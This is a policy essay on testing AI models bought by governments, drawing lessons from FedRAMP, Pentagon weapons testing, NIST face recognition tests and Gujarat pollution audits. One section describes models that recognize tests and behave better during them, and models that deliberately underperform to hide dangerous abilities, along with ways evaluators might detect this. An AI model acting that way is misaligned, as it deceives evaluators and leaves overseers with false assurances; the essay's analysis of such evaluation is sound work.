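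When several buyers accept the same test, its cost is spread over more sales. In April 2023 the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations for the 300 services on FedRAMP's list, or about five per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs spent an average of $380,000 on each review it sponsored, so five agencies that rely on one such review instead of each doing their own could save up to $1.5 million. The Global Fund similarly accepts approval by a strict national regulator in place of WHO's. FedRAMP could accept more reviews done for other buyers. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a proposal to let companies enter at the lowest level with a security audit they already have for private customers. But GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments, was still asking in 2026 for a fast track to the federal certificate.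 The easiest AI tests to share would be general ones, such as tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

New entrants also need a way to start small. FedRAMP (2026) now offers classes of certificate, so a company can begin with a cheaper one and move up as agencies show interest. The AI priority scheme instead reserved extra help before submission for companies that already had large customers. Free or subsidized testing would do more for competition if it went to small developers first. A small company that builds on someone else's model should also be able to reuse that model's test results and pay only for tests of what it has added.

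Quick retesting is the hardest feature to carry over to AI. ChatGPT received its Moderate authorization eight months after it was placed on the priority list. At its recent pace, Google would release about 20 new models in that time. FedRAMP copes by certifying the service around the model, which changes more slowly than the model does. A certificate for the model's behavior would have to be renewed with every new version, or it would soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

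Automated tests could keep up with frequent releases. Suppose a fixed set of tests takes two days to run and experts need another day to examine the failures. A developer releasing a model every 12 days would then spend a quarter of that time waiting, and less if testing began before the release. The agency would keep using the old version until the new one passed. A less frequent review, perhaps once a year, could cover things that change more slowly, such as how the developer trains its testers and handles faults.

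Agencies could also take fewer versions. An agency that updates its model every three months needs four tests a year, while one that takes every release at Google's pace needs about 30. But staff at the agency updating quarterly would sometimes use a model three months out of date, and a supplier might again end up maintaining a separate government product. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for routine work such as summarizing documents, but they may not be for finding security flaws before attackers do.

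Some agencies will want a new model before anyone has finished testing it. The Global Fund has a procedure for a similar problem with medicines. If too few approved versions of a medicine exist, an expert panel can allow purchases of one still under assessment, but only for a limited period. FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High throughout a review that lasted almost five years, and by the end it felt unable to refuse approval. An agency could instead let 500 employees try a new model for 60 days, with access ending automatically unless the model passes. If it fails, moving 500 people back to their old tool would be much easier than replacing email for the whole Justice Department.

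## Who runs the test and who pays for it

Companies that sought a FedRAMP certificate usually hired and paid the assessors who tested their services. The AI developers that signed the White House accord are due to hire their own auditors too. An assessor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. A buyer can avoid this conflict of interest by running the test itself, as the US military does with weapons, or by relying on a public laboratory, as many buyers of face recognition software do. A government can also keep private auditors but stop companies from choosing and paying them, which researchers tried with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

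### Weapons testing by the military

A weapon can meet its technical specifications and still be of little use in battle. The US military therefore runs operational tests, in which troops use a weapon under conditions as close to combat as possible. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO, calls these tests especially important for that reason.

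Until 1983, each military service largely evaluated the weapons it was buying, and officers who had spent years on a program did not want it to fail. Congress then created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had done badly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 in favor, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the officials in charge of a weapon. The services still carry out the tests, but the office approves their plans for major weapons, watches the tests and reports its own conclusions. By law, a major program can't go into full production until its operational test is complete, and the contractor's employees generally can't help run that test.

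The Sergeant York became one of the office's first cases. The Army quickly wanted 614 of these radar-directed guns to protect its forward troops from helicopters and planes. Two contractors built competing prototypes, and a single short trial served as both the development test and the operational test. GAO told Congress in 1984 that a check begun in November 1981 found the winner had not made required fixes to faults from the competition. The Army also called off a seven-month reliability test because the prototypes were too defective for it.

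Congress let the program continue but required Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to certify that the gun met its contract's performance specifications before any money was released. The new office monitored the next tests. Its director, Jack Krings, told Time that in simulated combat the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Weinberger canceled the program on 27 August 1985. The Army had already spent $1.8 billion and had planned to spend another $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985).

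By then, tests had been finding serious faults for almost four years. The Army could keep the program going despite those results until Congress made funding depend on them. The new office probably helped too, since it gave Weinberger an opinion from outside the Army, but we can't tell from this case how much each change contributed. GAO later recommended that fast-track programs include enough testing to settle such questions before the Pentagon approves production.

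Critics of the office have long complained that testing delays weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took up this argument in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (May 2025), writing that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work in the office that affected the military's ability to deploy the best systems quickly.

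GAO's evidence gives this argument only limited support. In a 2015 audit, GAO found that the office's oversight had led to few significant disputes and added little to programs' costs and schedules. Much of a delay can also come from fixing the faults a test finds. If a two-month test finds a fault that takes ten months to fix, the test accounts for only two months of the year lost.

Late testing may be a bigger problem than testing itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommended that testers help plan purchases from the start and test in repeated rounds, partly on digital copies of the weapon. GAO reports that the Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. A tester who joins early can point out that a requirement is too vague to test, which would have helped with Maven.

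Hegseth's order sharply reduced the office's staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian posts totaling 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, though the letter from Senator Warren's office puts the starting figure at 126. The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Using GAO's staffing figures, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about three to almost six in June, then fell to nearly four in January. These ratios leave out contractors from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, whose support the order also ended. For about two months, the remaining staff had no access to the test data that the institute managed.

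GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and with programs they lacked the expertise to oversee. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Former officials were less alarmed when the cuts began, saying in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. A faulty weapon that oversight missed could take years to come to light.

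In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, GAO identified concerns that the military services might be using this route to avoid operational tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly cover such programs. OMB's testing rules exempt national security systems, so an AI system that identifies targets may get an independent operational test only if the office oversees it.

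The office is independent of the people who run each weapons program, but the defense secretary, who also wants new weapons in service, controls its staff and budget. After the cuts, Congress passed a law that requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. An AI testing team inside a purchasing agency would face the same pressure from the agency's head.

### Face recognition tests at a public laboratory

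The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Taxpayers fund the tests. Any organization in the world can enter for free, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. NIST held a round of tests every two to four years until 2017, when it began letting developers submit software at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

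A developer signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) and sends its compiled software in an encrypted file. NIST can run the software without seeing the source code. It first checks that the software gives the same answers on its computers as on the developer's. It then measures the software's speed, runs the full test and publishes the results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives the software, so it can't hide a bad score by withdrawing after the test.

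*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains how NIST also guards against gaming. NIST does not give developers training images, and it forbids the software to adapt to the test images or contact an outside server. If software tries to contact one, NIST stops testing the organization's products and deletes all its reports. Developers must wait four months between submissions, partly so that they can't keep adjusting their software to the test.

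The tests measure two main kinds of error. A false match links photos of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photos of the same person. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and the user decides how high a score counts as a match. Raising that threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, so NIST compares products' false non-match rates at the same false match rate. It also reports errors separately for different types of photo and groups of people.

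When NIST searched large collections of photos in 2010, the best face recognition software failed to find the right person about 5 percent of the time. That figure fell to 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. Most of the later improvement came from deep neural networks, which developers would have adopted without NIST. But the public results may have encouraged weaker developers to catch up. An expert quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, described this effect when discussing related NIST tests. Separate results for different groups also revealed a problem that an average would have hidden. In 2019 NIST reported that many products falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

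NIST's agreement does not oblige it to favor participants for future contracts, but other buyers use the results. In many public and private contracts, buyers expect or explicitly require a NIST evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Under a 2022 Virginia law, the state's purchasing division can't approve facial recognition software for police unless NIST has evaluated it. The software must also have correctly identified at least 98 percent of true matches in a relevant NIST dataset, with minimal differences between demographic groups.

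Virginia's rule is easy for a buyer to check, but it doesn't specify a false match rate. A product could reach 98 percent by using a lenient threshold that also links many innocent people to photos of suspects. NIST's agreement also lets developers submit software that they don't sell, so a buyer needs proof that the product on offer contains the version NIST tested.

Even a top laboratory result may be a poor guide to performance in the field. In early 2017, the Japanese company NEC came first in a NIST test of face recognition from video. That June, South Wales Police used NEC's technology around the Champions League football final in Cardiff. It produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong. The police partly blamed poor-quality photos that other organizations had supplied.

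Even software that works well can also produce mostly false alerts when few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 100 of whom are on a watch list. Software that recognizes 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 92 percent of its alerts will be wrong. NEC's software may still have been the best available, but the police could not tell from its rank how many people they would stop by mistake. They could have estimated that only by running a trial with their own cameras, watch list and crowds.

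### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work, but the regulator rarely did more than glance at the reports because it considered them unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

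In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. The flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit covered the cost of real measurements. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within about ten days. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

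Near the end of the second year, the researchers rechecked factories under both systems, which let them compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

| Result in the final season | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
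| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59 percent did. The reform reduced false reporting by about 80 percent, but some auditors evidently still favored readings just below the limit.

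Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed one. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved instead of simply attracting more honest ones.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was 0.30 for water pollutants, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories accounted for part of the overall reduction, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

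The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most and many were still over the limit afterwards. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the fact that the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity, for the worst polluters. About 10 percent of the factories had lost a utility connection in the year before the study. Accurate reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had never imposed these penalties.

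The experiment can't show which part of the reform was responsible. Factories in the reformed group got random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and rechecks all at once, and the sample was too small to test each separately. The bonuses began a year later, and reported pollution in the reformed group then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that bonuses made auditors more accurate, but all the auditors in the reformed group became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

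The researchers also had reasons to expect the parts to work best together. If factories choose their auditors, a lenient auditor still gets more business, even with occasional rechecks. If nobody rechecks the readings, a factory can bribe an auditor it did not choose. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to invent them. A government that adopted only random assignment could not count on getting the same results as Gujarat.

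More frequent inspections seemed to achieve less. A companion report, Duflo and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a separate part of the project in which retired regulators raised the number of inspections from about two to four a year. In preliminary results, factories got more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers thought this was because penalties came several steps after an inspection.

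### Access, secret questions and the choice of tester for AI

NIST can run face recognition software on its own machines because it works on ordinary computers. A frontier model needs much more specialized hardware, and its trained parameters are among its developer's most valuable secrets. Outside evaluators therefore often use the model through the developer's servers. The developer may then be able to see the test questions, and the evaluator has to trust that the tested model is the one customers will get.

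An evaluator could reduce this problem by running the model in a secure government facility. It could also repeat some of the questions later through an ordinary customer account. If the model scored 92 percent in the official test and 80 percent through the customer account, the evaluator would have good reason to ask what had changed. Open-weight models don't need these precautions, since the evaluator can run its own copy.

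Secret questions lose some of their value if a developer can take the test as often as it likes. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that are all truly 80 percent accurate, and their mistakes are independent. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average, through luck alone. With three versions, the best score will be only 1.1 points too high on average.

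NIST's four-month wait would limit a developer to about three attempts a year, but at Google's recent pace, roughly nine out of ten new models would go untested. For frontier models, an evaluator would do better to draw fresh questions from a large private collection each time and publish every score. This costs more than reusing one test because someone has to keep adding questions and make sure each set is equally hard.

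Agencies would still need their own acceptance tests, but the people who chose a product should not be the only ones to judge it. A separate team could run the test and give its results to the official who decides whether to pay.

The Gujarat experiment has the clearest implications for the accord's auditors. Developers could pay a fixed amount into a common fund instead of hiring auditors directly, and a public body could assign auditors at random from an approved list. CAISI or another evaluator could then repeat a fifth of the tests without warning, and auditors whose results held up could earn more the following year. Rechecks should be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between an audit and a recheck. An evaluator can rerun the same questions on the same version of a model, although the model's answers may still vary somewhat.

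The comparison with Gujarat has limits. Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms, but few firms may have the skills to audit the six companies that signed the accord. Random assignment might also send a developer's secrets to an auditor that does other work for a competitor, so the public body would have to screen for conflicts first. Gujarat's auditors compared measurements with a legal limit, while AI auditors must also judge whether a company monitors its models well enough. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, so bonuses for accuracy would suit only the parts of the audit with measurable answers.

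Developers would also need a reason to act on bad results. The accord has no penalties comparable to the loss of electricity in Gujarat, but a government buyer could withhold new orders until a developer fixed the problem.

### Models that recognize a test

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly that day and neglect them afterwards. Volkswagen automated this kind of deception in its diesel cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had first noticed the difference by measuring exhaust from cars on the road.

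An AI model may behave differently in a test even if its developer never intended it to. Test tasks often contain clues that a model can learn to respond to, such as invented company names or a temptation that seems too convenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release.

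When a model can recognize tests, the results can greatly understate how often it breaks rules. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share r of real tasks, recognizes a share d of test tasks as tests, and always follows the rule when it recognizes one. It will then break the rule in only r × (1 − d) of the test tasks. If r is 1 percent and d is 80 percent, a test of 1,000 tasks will find about two violations instead of ten. An agency that allows up to five would accept the model.

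In principle, an evaluator who knew d could correct the result by dividing the measured rate by 1 − d. If a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can count how often it mentions a test. But a model may recognize a test without writing this down, or mention a test without changing its behavior, so the count is a warning sign and not a reliable estimate of d.

None of the three arrangements solves this problem by itself. An independent auditor can honestly report a misleading score, and a public laboratory can keep its questions secret but write them so that they look like test questions. Agencies have an advantage because they can build tests from their own past work, with real documents and the tools their staff use. They would have to protect any personal information in those records, especially if the model runs on a developer's servers.

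Agencies can also check a sample of the model's work once the model is in use, much as the engineering colleges made unannounced visits in Gujarat. In the example above, a review of 1,000 real tasks would find about ten violations if the reviewers caught them all. The model would already have made those mistakes in real work, so an agency should begin with tasks where staff can correct errors before they harm anyone.

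This approach won't work for the most dangerous capabilities, since nobody should wait for a real attack to learn that a model can help plan one. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of these capabilities. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for CAISI, which stops ordinary refusals but may not reveal an ability the model is hiding. Evaluators can look for hidden abilities by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score rises suspiciously fast, but this requires much deeper access than a customer account provides.

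## Who should answer to the public for testing

Presidents, legislators, agency staff and developers all claim the right to make some of the decisions about testing, including what to test, how many errors are acceptable, and who may see the results. Part of their disagreement is about facts, such as whether a model is reliable enough for a job, and better evidence could end it. The rest is about who has the authority to decide, which better testing would not settle even if everyone accepted the results. One way to check an argument about authority is to ask whether its supporters would still accept it if the political parties involved were swapped.

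### Whether a supplier may refuse

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argued on democratic grounds against supplier limits during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned defense companies would create a "corporatocracy" if they went beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with. His better point is that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that writes such a term gains a say in those decisions, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a similar position, telling Anthropic's Dario Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses.

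Luckey's argument applies less strongly to a supplier that withholds a model until it has been tested, because the buyer and supplier can agree on the pass mark before they sign a contract.

Amodei argued against this partly from what Anthropic knew about Claude's failures. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. He also acknowledged that the Pentagon may choose other contractors. Wiblin (2026) replied to Luckey directly in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, arguing that democracy lets voters choose the leaders who make national security decisions but does not oblige anyone to supply those leaders with whatever they want on whatever terms they set.

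Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use of AI as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll makes it harder to claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but it doesn't give a company authority to set policy, and the next poll could have the opposite result.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts both that Lockheed Martin should not sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions, and that a company may decline work it objects to. The company keeps its limits and the Pentagon finds another vendor, without either forcing the other to give way.

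This works only if there is another vendor. When Hegseth met Amodei, Claude was the only AI model used for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A sole supplier's refusal does come close to a veto. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by keeping a second tested model available, which would also give it an alternative if the first one failed a test.

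In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues more harshly that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, no government will let a private company keep the final say over it. Wiblin answers that Thompson predicts how powerful states behave without justifying it. He adds that a government with this fear would have regulated the whole industry, but this one punished a single company and offered its rivals looser terms. That is a good answer on the Anthropic case, but if models do become that powerful, Thompson's argument would support public control over every developer, probably including compulsory tests.

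Rozenshtein reverses the politics by imagining a president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of Anthropic's defenders would want that president to be free to drop the company, which is consistent if they also accept xAI's right to refuse. Consistency is harder for supporters of the Pentagon's approach, who would have to let the same president label xAI a security risk and bar military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work. Few of them would probably accept that, which suggests the punishment was the weakest part of the Pentagon's position.

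The Pentagon and a developer can agree on how reliable a system is and still disagree about whether to use it. Suppose tests find that a targeting system picks the wrong target once in 1,000 decisions and human crews do so once in 500. The Pentagon may see an improvement, while the developer may still not want its product choosing whom to kill. The elected government should decide what risks its forces take, and the developer should decide only whether to take part.

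### Contracts or statutes

Even if every supplier cooperated, someone in government would have to choose which tests to require. Contracts are the quickest way to require them, because an agency can add a test to its next solicitation without waiting for Congress. The agency's staff also know what the product has to do. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, an essay in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, called procurement a critical regulatory lever that researchers and policymakers had overlooked.

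In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) explains how a mild preference can turn into a rule. An agency first gives bidders some credit for taking part in a voluntary government evaluation. Later it requires them to take part to be eligible. Prime contractors then demand the same of the developers whose models they use, because a contractor that falsely certifies compliance can be liable under the False Claims Act, an antifraud law.

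Her most encouraging precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make their ordinary products accessible than to maintain a separate line for the government, and private customers began asking for the same documentation. AI testing could spread the same way, although Section 508 began with an act of Congress.

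Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, has argued that developers should have to pass federal reviews to remain eligible for government contracts, according to Index.vn. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the group recommended selecting developers rather than individual models for review, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power behind it.

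The best-known objection comes from Mulligan and Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* (2019). Their first example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. A defendant challenged its use up to the state supreme court, but the courts could not establish how the software took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about this, and concluded that it had left the choice to the vendor. They also cite a study in which researchers requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and details of how it was developed.

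They trace the problem to procurement law, which aims for good prices and fair competition. When a federal agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons that a court can review, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from notice and comment. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge an award, so a defendant sentenced with the help of COMPAS has no standing to object to how the state bought it.

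An acceptance test can also include a policy decision that is easy to miss. Suppose a benefits agency receives a million claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. At one setting, a fraud detector catches 9,000 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claimants, or 49,500 people. At a stricter setting, it catches 6,000 and wrongly flags 1 percent, or 9,900 people. A contracting officer who requires bidders to catch 90 percent of fraud may think of the figure as a technical specification, but it commits the agency to the first setting, which wrongly flags 39,600 more people than the second.

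Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policymaking. They propose impact assessments, public involvement, and systems designed so that staff can see and question the values built into them. They also suggest shared centers, modeled on federal digital teams, to provide technical expertise that individual agencies lack. This is a good approach to setting error rates for benefits or policing, but it would be excessive for a tool that formats spreadsheets.

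GSA revised its AI clause heavily after two rounds of comments, which shows that procurement can include public participation. But many of the comments came from companies and their trade groups, and agencies don't hold comment periods on the tests in ordinary solicitations.

Military AI contracts are further from public view. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman describes how OpenAI agreed to terms with the Pentagon within days, then changed them after a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users were boycotting ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced the new wording, which barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, by posting an internal memo on social media. Public pressure influenced the contract, but mainly through AI company employees and ChatGPT users. Tillipman adds that the government interprets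 such terms first, and a contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling.

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them and the companies further down the supply chain. A developer that doesn't want federal business can ignore them, even if its model is dangerous. Contract requirements are also easy to reverse, because a new administration can rewrite OMB's memos without a vote in Congress. A testing rule that one party favors may last only until the other wins the presidency.

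However, Tillipman's later article shows that government programs can outlast the people who created them. FedRAMP began as OMB guidance and later became law. A defense cybersecurity program that contractors resisted for years traces back to a 2010 executive order. A testing program may therefore survive a change of president while its content changes completely. That could be worse than abolishing the program if everyone still treats its certificate as a sign of safety.

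The claim that contracts draw on expertise is also weaker than it was. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, an article on the Pentagon's AI strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs have depleted the government's purchasing workforce just as officials have gained more discretion to waive safeguards.

Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to set the rules, and points out that only legislation would still bind the government after it changes suppliers. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, also calls for Congress to get involved. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, was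 circulating by June.

Congress is slow, and a statute that named a particular benchmark could be obsolete before it took effect. Members may also fail to agree, and agencies would keep buying untested products while they waited. It seems best for Congress to decide by statute which developers need testing, who tests them, what the testers publish and how a company can appeal, and for agencies to choose tests for their own tasks by contract.

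Both parties have reason to support this division. A Democrat who likes using an OMB memo to require testing for civil rights harms should expect a Republican to delete the requirement, and a Republican who likes neutrality tests should expect a Democrat to delete those. Each has reason to put whatever they most want to keep into law. It should become clearer whether contracts reach enough developers as GSA's clause spreads. But evidence about the tool's accuracy can't settle whether an unelected contracting officer should have the authority to choose an acceptable rate of false accusations.

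### What the public should see

The government has good reason to keep some of its testing secret. Tillipman, a critic of the White House's unpublished review framework, accepts that developers would quickly game a frontier test if they could read its prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring rules. A report that explained how a model broke into a power company's network could help criminals. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and competitors could learn what an unreleased model can do from its early results.

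Critics of the framework mostly ask for partial publication. In September, 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that officials might withhold parts of the framework for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would help entrench those companies' models.

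Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that supports rigorous testing of frontier models, sued for the documents on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

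Keeping the standard secret does more damage than keeping the test questions secret, because outsiders who hear that a model passed can't tell whether the pass mark was demanding or whether a rival had to meet a higher one. A losing bidder can't tell either. Tillipman expects that a company could challenge the published terms of a solicitation but might never be able to challenge the classified benchmark behind them.

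NIST's face recognition tests already combine secret questions with public results. Frontier models need more care, but the same division could work.

| Information | Who could see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the test covers, how it works and the pass mark | Everyone | Companies can prepare, and voters can judge the standard |
| Scores, sample sizes and the version tested | Everyone, after release | Buyers can compare products |
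| Serious faults | The developer first, then everyone once it has fixed them | Early publication could help attackers |
| Live questions and attack methods | Testers and a few outside checkers | Developers could train models on them |
| Classified threat information | Cleared officials and legislators | It could reveal intelligence sources |

Tillipman proposes a similar structure. CAISI would publish a common method, accredited outside assessors would use it to test models, and the NSA would supply threat details in a classified annex. Using outside assessors would also reduce the danger of giving one institution early access to every leading model.

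In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its standards, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They also asked whether independent experts could take part, and how a company could offer technical evidence or appeal. Their main example was the June order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it had to shut both models off for everyone. The government took 18 days to fully lift the restrictions, after negotiations the public could not follow.

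When test results are classified, reporting them to legislators, as the Pentagon's weapons testing office does, is a reasonable compromise. But legislators can't discuss secret findings with voters, few have the staff to check a technical result, and a majority may be reluctant to embarrass a president of its own party. These reports should supplement public summaries, not replace them.

The senators all belong to the party out of power, which wants to see what the administration is doing, so the coalition's letter is better evidence that the demand isn't merely partisan. Republicans who are comfortable with a secret benchmark now might object if a Democratic president used one in 2029 to delay xAI's next release for a month.

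How much a particular disclosure would help an attacker is largely a factual question that security specialists could assess item by item. An agency shouldn't have final authority over that judgment if it can classify the evidence of its own mistakes.

### Tests of political opinions

GSA's AI clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". There is a respectable case for testing neutrality, even if that phrase invites suspicion. Agencies serve people of every political view. A chatbot that explains unemployment benefits shouldn't add commentary on the welfare state, and a tool that summarizes public comments on a regulation shouldn't describe one side's arguments more generously. Mulligan and Bamberger's work supports this case. If vendors build values into their systems without public input, the government should want to know what those values are.

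Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias, but said officials could use the word "ideological" to exclude a company because of content they disliked (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but still left officials some room to pressure a vendor. Tillipman had criticized the March draft in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026). According to a summary of her essay, the draft addressed real gaps, including insufficient authority to test, but combined those fixes with "politically derived performance conditions".

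Officials have already applied this kind of language too broadly. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth and others called Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons "woke AI". Those limits had nothing to do with whether Claude's answers were politically slanted.

Other rules increase the business a developer could lose. The Energy Department treats compliance with the "unbiased AI" principles as material to eligibility for awards and payment, according to Tillipman's June article, and applies its clause to subcontractors at every level. Under a presidential memorandum from the same month, defense and intelligence agencies must end contracts, where lawful, with firms whose pattern of conduct conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies. A developer might reasonably make its model more agreeable to the administration without waiting for anyone to test it.

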